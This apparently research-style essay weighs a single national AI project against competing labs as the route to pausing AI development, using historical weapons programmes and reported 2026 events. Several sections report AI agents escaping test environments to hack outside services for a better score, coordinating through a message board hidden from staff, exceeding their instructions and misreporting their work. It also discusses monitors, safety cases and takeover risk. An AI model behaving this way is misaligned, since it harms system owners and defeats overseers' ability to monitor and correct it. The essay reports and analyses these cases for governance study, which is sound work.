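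The halt had covered only test explosions. Both countries went on designing weapons and building missiles, and Los Alamos secretly ran experiments with extremely small nuclear yields to check that its bombs were safe against accidents. President Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. A year later, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they found hardest to check.

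Three rival powers stopped testing nuclear weapons for 34 months despite the Cold War, several times longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. It helped that each already had enough bombs to deter an attack. The end of the moratorium is less encouraging for supporters of a single national project, because Khrushchev could resume testing without anyone else's agreement, just as he had been able to stop.

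### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for any other country. This is the clearest example here of one authority closing a national weapons project while a rival continued. The United States gave up fairly little by stopping, because it had nuclear weapons and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological ones were of much military use.

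The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate the treaty and was one of its three depositary governments. At about the same time, it was expanding its own weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

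Soviet leaders had the authority to end their biological weapons programme and had promised by treaty to do so. They continued because the weapons seemed valuable and they had little chance of getting caught. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments argued about the cause for years. They learned the programme's true size only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

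The United States had stopped, but people inside the Soviet programme didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991 and found nothing.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable diplomatic achievement and note no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it came into force. The absence of attacks is good evidence about the use of these weapons but poor evidence about their development, since the Soviet Union broke the treaty on a huge scale without attacking anyone. This distinction matters more for AI, because a stored biological weapon does little harm unless somebody releases it or it leaks, whereas an AI system could be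 dangerous as soon as its developer starts running it.

### What a few chosen cases can show

In several of these cases a single authority failed to stop, and in several others separate parties did stop, so a single authority neither guarantees a stop nor is required for one. The cases don't show how often either happens. If single projects stopped half the time when they should, three picked at random would still all fail to stop one time in eight, and historians didn't pick the Manhattan Project, the hydrogen bomb and *Challenger* at random. They write about projects that ended in an explosion, and may never learn of a programme whose director quietly cancelled a dangerous experiment, because it may have left only a memo.

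The cases also differ in much more than the number of organisations involved. The biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for some months, while Truman believed he might be giving up his country's security. A Soviet test in the atmosphere would have shown up within days, but the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. If the sacrifice involved and the ease of checking explain most of what happened, merging the developers would matter less than reducing what they lose by stopping or improving the means of checking, which have advanced a good deal since 1975.

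The distinction between single projects and divided fields is rough. Three governments were able to keep a test moratorium partly because each had already brought its own weapons work under one authority. Supporters of consolidation can fairly argue that two national AI projects could reach a deal more easily than a dozen companies could. But secrecy inside the national weapons programmes let the Soviet Union prepare its tests unseen.

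They can also reply that a wartime project built to win is a poor guide to one built for caution. The Manhattan Project was founded to build an atomic bomb, not to decide whether the world should have one. A project whose staff, budget and reputation depended on preventing a disaster might treat a halt as success, and none of these cases involved a project like that. The reply is strong for an international body such as MAGIC. It is weaker for a national project meant to beat China, which would have much the same purpose as the wartime one, and some proposals openly take the Manhattan Project as their model.

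The reply also assumes that a project keeps the purpose its founders gave it. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler and ended up building a weapon that his commander meant for the Soviet Union. The head of NASA, a civilian agency, told the Senate in 1982 that safety was one of the shuttle programme's primary objectives, but less than four years later NASA managers were asking engineers to prove that a launch would fail.

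## How AI companies have acted when safety called for delay

Until the summer of 2026, an AI company worried about a model usually delayed its release and carried on with the research. In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, so staff could test it further. It came out less than a month later. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then stopped some of its training for the first time.

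### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, apparently to get a better score. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI took a week to discover the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

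OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, on the latest models it meant to release. This halt lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

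Before it restarted the halted work, the company separated its training systems more strictly from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring to many more of them. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it covers. If it raises a serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA's launch reviews normally did. Such a rule is easier to keep when a pause interrupts one training run than when it delays work for months.

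On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point while it worked out protections. This is the closest any episode has come so far to the kind of pause that supporters of consolidation have in mind, although the danger was hacking rather than automated research.

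The pause was short. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that around 20 August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

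OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind that judgement. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier model tried to do so 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, so the time seems to have been useful. But OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, had also set the threshold, run the tests and decided when the results were good enough.

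### A second halt and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training again in September after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services, and that the halt lasted 11 days, until 1 October. This halt seems to have been broader than the summer one, because KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says the company resumed internal use of its most advanced AI as well as training. OpenAI's earlier precautions had evidently missed something, but the company was willing to stop again when it found out.

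During this halt, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

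The company shelved a finished model despite the expense, apparently because researchers objected. It then turned to making future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. The decision therefore protected customers but did little to slow progress towards automated research. The company also had some commercial reason to shelve the model, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work.

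### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests, after an outside firm's mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

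The slowdown that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different in that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if its progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory by then.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other steps. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited the internal use of one model until it could test that model further. It would also try the 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

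Anthropic kept selling its existing models, including two it had released three weeks earlier. It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but it did not count the staff moves. Those could matter more, because undone work doesn't accumulate during a pause the way untried techniques and idle chips do. But AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company may need the reassigned engineers less than it would have a year ago.

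Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the public statement were false, a whistleblower would probably come forward. People raised similar doubts about OpenAI's summer halt, since a company could cite safety as its reason for interrupting a training run that was going badly. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. They should be able to settle such questions if the company lets them publish what they find.

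### What the companies have promised in writing

Most frontier developers have a written safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the protections each would require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of these policies, found that they commonly include promises to withhold a model from release, or to stop developing it, if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready. Only a promise to stop development would do much to slow automated research.

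Anthropic's commitment to pause has changed the most. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, with a narrow exception for emergencies. In February 2026, a new version said Anthropic would delay development until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it had a significant lead. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Futurism, was that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one company paused while others continued without strong protections.

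Suppose Anthropic were two months ahead of its rivals and needed six months to make that case. The old policy would have required it to wait all six months, whereas the new one would let it resume after two. If Anthropic were level with its rivals, this part of the policy would require no delay. The company has written into its rules the claim that competition limits how long a developer can stop, which is the second premise of the argument for consolidation. The policy is useful evidence of what Anthropic expects to do, but a company has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals make a burdensome promise pointless.

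OpenAI's framework has been partly tested in cybersecurity. When Astra approached the Critical level, the company halted some of the model's training and continued the rest under tighter controls. On 18 August, while its largest run was still on hold, it announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI says the revision will extend the rules to cover more of the training process, and the Hugging Face incident was a good reason to do that. Still, if a company can rewrite its rules when they become burdensome, its promise is weaker than the original wording suggests.

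No company has reported developing AI that can fully automate AI research, so nobody has seen how these policies would work in that situation.

### The money at stake

OpenAI's summer halt came at an awkward time for its finances. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year.

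A loss of $12.3 billion a quarter is about $135 million a day. If losses continued at that rate, OpenAI would have to cover about another $1.9 billion for every two weeks it waited for a new product to improve its income. That delay would be much more expensive than the safety work itself. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

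A company that pauses training can earn some money by using the freed chips to serve paying customers, if the same chips can do both jobs. OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The extra revenue makes a short pause cheaper, but this benefit shrinks once customers start leaving for better models.

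Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, it announced that it was delaying the training of its latest AI model. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay, although investors may have been reacting to something else. They might also react quite differently if the company announced that it was stopping for a year.

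The pressure also extends well beyond the companies' own shareholders. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A long halt across the industry could therefore cut the savings of millions of people who have never bought shares in an AI company, and they would complain to politicians.

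### Can companies pause while they compete?

On a favourable reading, these events show that companies can pause without merging or being required to by law. OpenAI halted training twice within three months, while its main rival was earning over 70 per cent more and its own investors wanted it to catch up. This is evidence against the view that only a company with a comfortable lead would pause. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model less than two weeks after going public, and that OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship.

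A more sceptical reading is that companies pause only for as long as their competitive position allows. One of OpenAI's halts lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, apart from the few runs it held back longer, and Anthropic's delay has lasted six weeks so far. All of these are shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. No company has yet paused for longer than its lead, or stayed paused after a rival overtook it.

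The companies' own statements suggest they doubt they could pause for long by themselves. Anthropic's policy makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors, and Amodei compared the six weeks with the gap between companies. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate pacing between companies and countries. Google, meanwhile, kept releasing new models.

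Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have felt able to wait because China was falling behind and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems. He attributed China's lag to American companies making it harder for Chinese developers to train on American models' answers. If he is right, Anthropic became more willing to slow down when competition eased, as supporters of consolidation would predict, but competition can also ease enough for a short pause without a merger.

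OpenAI's halts also involved a different kind of problem from a pause at the automated-research threshold. The company had to separate its computers from the internet and watch its agents more closely, and its engineers knew broadly how to do both. They could list the repairs and restart each piece of work when its repairs were done. A company whose AI could design its own successors might have to work out whether it could trust that AI, and nobody knows how long that would take or what would count as finishing.

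These pauses show that companies will accept delays of some weeks, even expensive ones, to fix a known problem or prepare for the next model, so it would be a mistake to assume that they will stop only if forced. But none of the pauses was a long halt at the threshold, and on present evidence it would be unwise to count on any of these companies to stop for a year while a rival carried on.

### A company with no rivals

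Merging the leading American developers into one company could make a long pause much more affordable. A company that stops improving its models today can go on selling the old ones, but its income falls as customers move to newer models elsewhere. The merged company would have no leading American rival, so it would keep most of its customers unless they were willing to switch to Chinese models.

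Having no competitors could also make a company less careful. OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since users who caught the model misreporting its work could have switched to Claude or Gemini. Without those alternatives, most of them would have had to put up with it, and the people arguing against release would have had one fewer argument.

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety in another way, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work only if there are other companies to turn down. After a merger, an engineer who disliked the merged company's approach to safety could only stay and argue or leave frontier development.

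Mowshowitz is less impressed by the Race to the Top. He points out that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example on safety, which encourages others to race too, and he considers even the best current standard badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead. If Mowshowitz is right, a merger would lose little of value by ending this competition. Amodei's account is partly self-serving, but the mechanism he describes is specific and believable. It may well have spread some useful practices without producing anything close to adequate safety.

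A merged company would still have investors who wanted their money back. It would inherit the companies' data centres, debts and losses, and its chips would lose value even during a pause. An investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can now buy shares in Google instead. With only one company, investors who wanted faster progress would have no alternative, and so more reason to try to replace its directors. A pause would also delay the whole industry's returns, so the directors might face less pressure from competitors but more from everyone who had paid for the computers.

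## Plans for a government-run project and the pressures on it

A government could own the merged project, so no investors would be waiting for a return. The project's behaviour at a dangerous threshold would then depend largely on politicians' instructions.

### What the project would be for

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (*Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). By AGI, the commission meant AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

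A director with this mandate who halted work for six months would be failing at the assigned task, even with good reasons for halting. Congress might not agree to a gentler mandate, since Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. Their top priority for a national project is a substantial lead over China. They would have the project gain that lead by delaying Chinese AI work and protecting American laboratories from theft, and only then push on towards superintelligence.

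They also want the project to be able to halt if it suffers a serious security breach, if superintelligence looks too hard to control, or if oversight of the project is failing. They say these checks must be in place well before anyone needs them. They add that better intelligence about Chinese progress might leave America free not to build superintelligence at all.

A project with the power to halt could use a large lead to pause, if it were willing to let the lead shrink. Delaying China could allow a longer pause. If sabotage cut Chinese progress to half speed, an American project with an eight-month lead could halt for 16 months before China caught up. But China would be unlikely to see the halt as restraint while American agents were disrupting its laboratories, and it might retaliate. Harris and Harris accept that their approach risks escalation, though they think the present course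 also risks it.

Harris and Harris are less clear about what the project should do if the evidence on control stays bad. The researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI at between 10 and 80 per cent. Project leaders who believed those estimates would have good reason to halt before they got close to building one. But Harris and Harris are optimistic about control, and they argue that America can't let fear of failure hold it back in a race with China. Leaders could therefore use their report to support either continuing or stopping.

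*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes a public AI project that would not take part in a race. If the two companies failed financially, the government would turn their research into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. The project would aim to make AI as useful as possible to the public. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial, and they would limit the resources used for training according to the costs and benefits to the public.

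A project with that mandate could pause easily, because it would lose only the benefits of a better model. However, Google, Meta and other private developers would presumably carry on, so this wouldn't be a single project even within the United States. The plan also depends on a financial collapse that hasn't happened.

### Who could stop it

A mandate sets the project's purpose, but a pause also requires people with the power to call one. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* gives a detailed plan with seven features that would let the project's leaders give up its goal if they couldn't reach it safely. It assumes that the goal would be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project.

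One feature is a system for getting bad news to the top. Technical staff would report on their models every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's rules used a factor of 2, Anthropic's 4 and Google DeepMind's 6. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, OpenAI's factor would trigger four reports, Anthropic's two and Google DeepMind's one. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

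The reporting threshold would be lower than the threshold for a halt, so leaders would have some time to prepare. A board of technical experts would decide how much risk was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage for a single project here, because it could apply one set of pause thresholds without worrying that a less careful company would gain from ignoring them. But researchers don't yet have good tests for the most dangerous capabilities. She thinks the project should pause if they clearly couldn't develop such tests in time.

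The plan would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. A credible concern would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

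This would have helped the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch, since they could have stopped the countdown first and argued afterwards. But a halt of a few hours does a project little harm. The decision is harder when the halt has already lasted three months and the problem has no obvious solution.

The plan puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. The board would have to approve each model before its main training began, after that training ended, before staff used the model for their own research, and whenever it gained access to more systems. Each approval would require a supermajority and a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that going ahead is safe. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A project that obeyed these rules would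 stop by default, which makes the plan a serious answer to the problem of pausing but also makes it hard to imagine Congress passing it together with a mandate to race.

Congress would give the board its powers by law, so in principle the president couldn't overrule it. One model for the board is an existing nuclear safety body, whose five members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. If a supermajority meant two thirds, four of the five would have to agree to continue, so two could block it. But a president facing two objectors would need to replace only one of them to go ahead, and the plan includes no protection against dismissal. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk its members accept.

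The board would get evidence from two separate teams that weren't building the models. One would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, and the other would audit how the project handled its risks. Neither team could stop the project's work, but they would make a warning harder to suppress. Researchers who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous and have a representative put their case to a panel, though it is unclear whether whistleblower laws would protect them.

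People outside the project would learn much less. Its auditors might include an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and each report must be released to the public within 60 days, with any secrets removed. If a warning just missed one report, the public might not hear of it for about eight months, as long as the whole American lead over China in the earlier example. Even then, officials could black out the relevant pages.

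Another division would track China's progress. It would be separate from the teams building AI, because they might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. It would also plan for an American pause, in which the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally share evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. A national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance so that a treaty could be enforced. This work could be exempt from the main project's secrecy so that other countries could take part. The division and the laboratory could help a pause last, though they would do little to start one.

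The remaining feature is a hard limit on automated AI research. The board would cap how much the project's own AI could speed up its work, because people have to keep up with what they are supervising. At thirty times the old pace, reviewers would face about a month's worth of research every day. The limit would slow the project at the threshold that worries people most, before anyone had to call an emergency halt. It would also be the rule the project's leaders were most tempted to relax if China seemed to be catching up.

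### What the government did in 2026

The United States has no national AI project, but its government spent much of 2026 deciding what AI companies could do. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over a contract for classified work. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the military's use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, and tried to label it a "supply chain risk".

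*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the government were still fighting in court in August, and that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic wanted a restriction on how the military could use AI, and the government wanted it removed. Because the dispute was about military use, it doesn't show how officials would respond to a warning about training, but it does suggest that they resent being refused by AI developers.

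The government was more cautious about releases. President Trump had promised to free AI from government constraints, but after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, the White House prepared to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so.

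An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for testing models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a full launch 12 days later.

A government that badly wants to beat China was still willing to hold back its own country's best models, which is evidence against the view that national rivalry rules out any delay. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But these interventions were brief and concerned release, and release has little effect on the pace of automated research.

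They also show who might set a threshold in practice. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models the system covers. The director consults other officials and uses secret tests of the models' hacking ability, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that when the White House finished the rest of the system in August, it wouldn't say what the rules were or who had seen them. If officials are this secretive about rules for private companies, they would probably reveal even less about a project of their own.

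On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of one page plus signatures. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Staff monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and try to prevent it from breaking into other systems.
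- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

Neither this account nor Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions any duty to halt training, internal use or release. A company might have to stop to fix a problem, as OpenAI was doing that week, but that would be its own decision. The accord is voluntary, although the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn it into law.

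Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start". Outside auditors and regular meetings between the companies could still be useful, since a joint pause would need people who can check what each company is doing. But the president asked for better supervision and no delay, even with most of the leading companies in one room and OpenAI's training still halted.

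### The case for a government

These events happened under one administration, and a different one might behave differently. Governments also have some advantages that no company can match.

The most obvious pressure is money. If OpenAI kept losing money at the rate it did in the second quarter of 2026, its operating loss would be about $49 billion a year. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of what Congress decides to spend each year. On that basis, covering OpenAI's losses for a year would take about 3 per cent of what Congress decides to spend. That is a lot of money, but Congress could pay it without having to sell a new product.

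Some plans for a national project would give up this advantage. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything, so they would let private investors keep funding the development of more capable AI in return for a share of the profits from models that are safe to sell. Those investors would want new models to sell. Ordinary government budgeting creates a different pressure, because agencies generally lose money they don't spend by the end of the year. A project that paused in March might have to find something to spend its training budget on by September. To protect the project from budget disputes, Harris and Harris recommend funding that doesn't expire, which would also let the project pause without losing unspent money.

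Governments also answer to voters, most of whom own no part of an AI company and would suffer from a disaster. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. A public official who did that could face a congressional inquiry and lose the next election. But much of the project would be secret, and voters can't punish officials for decisions they don't know about. Voters are also more likely to notice China overtaking America than a catastrophe that a pause prevented. A president who paused for a year would have to justify visibly losing ground to China by citing a danger that few people had been allowed to examine.

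The strongest advantage of a government-run project is that a government can bargain with other governments. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the federal government has access to classified intelligence and an ability to coordinate with international partners that no private company can replicate. A company can only ask China's developers to slow down, whereas a president can offer to relax export controls or tariffs in return, or threaten to tighten them. A president can also close a national weapons project he thinks isn't worth having, as Nixon did with the biological weapons programme.

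But most of these advantages don't depend on a merger. The president can negotiate with China whoever owns the laboratories, and Congress could compensate private companies for a delay. A national project would make a promise to pause easier to keep, because the president could halt American development with one order, but harder to believe if the project was founded to beat China. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China seriously. A project staffed by people with that view might never try the negotiations that are the best argument for putting a government in charge.

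### Control by degrees

The government may never merge the companies. Google's AI is part of most of its products, so splitting it off would damage one of the world's largest businesses and probably lead to years of lawsuits. Many officials also believe America is ahead because of competition. They can get much of what they want in smaller steps, such as putting inspectors in the laboratories, appointing company directors or requiring approval for large training runs. They can add more measures as they become more worried. The events of 2026 fit this pattern better than they fit a new Manhattan Project.

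A government that gradually gained control over AI companies could pause development without merging them, if it had the power to stop training at every company. However, it may gain other powers first. Officials can now hold back a release, but they have no clear authority to stop a training run. They also have more immediate reasons to seek control over military uses and foreign customers than over the speed of research. The government could therefore direct the companies towards national goals for years before it could stop their training.

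The government might concentrate AI development without buying any AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve so many chips for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, the project would have no American rivals, though the companies would still legally exist.

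The officials who could stop everyone else's training would then also decide whether their own project should continue. If AI reached the threshold and they halted all large training runs in the private sector, they could plausibly argue for an exemption because their security would be tighter, China would still be working, and safety researchers would need access to the most capable models. Some of this might be true. But the project's lead would grow every month that private developers stayed stopped, and Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to run such a project could end up with more power than any leader in history.

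American nuclear safety law treats private operators and the government differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets binding rules for commercial power stations and can refuse them a licence. The board that oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants can inspect them and make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board whose decisions would bind the AI project, so Congress would have to impose a limit on a national security programme that it has never imposed on the weapons plants.

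Favouritism is also possible with several companies. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could block one company's model and approve a competitor's because his family had invested in the competitor. But the blocked company would know what had happened, and could go to court or to the newspapers with evidence from its own models. If the government had taken all the chips, private laboratories would have no frontier models to compare with the project's, and they might not know that its training was still running.

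## Studies of a pause imposed on several companies by law

Supporters of consolidation assume that competing companies would not reliably stop together, even if the law required it. If they are wrong, the American government could halt AI development at a threshold without merging the companies. It would need a rule requiring every company to stop at the same point and a way to catch any company that broke it.

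Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that politicians will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. Researchers have nevertheless described several mechanisms in some detail.

### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei's waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days and cover only models significantly more capable than earlier ones. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested making companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research.

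With a wait that long, the public would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, so outsiders would have time to find out what it could do. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The rule burdens companies little unless AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt such a speedup have less reason to object.

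A waiting period slows every company without stopping any of them at a threshold. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean describe a stricter version, a "freeze". The regulator picks a level of capability, and no company may use a model above that level for AI research. This would pause one kind of internal use, but people could still do research without AI or with weaker models.

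To enforce either rule, auditors would have to look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. It would like to exempt testing and safety research, but exemptions create loopholes. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to make a safety test run faster, then use the same code to train the next model.

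### Capping the compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes first making companies report how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Its example company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. The next step is to cap the share spent on making AI more capable, perhaps at 15 per cent. The company could use the freed chips to serve more customers or to study safety.

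They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that might follow automated research, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

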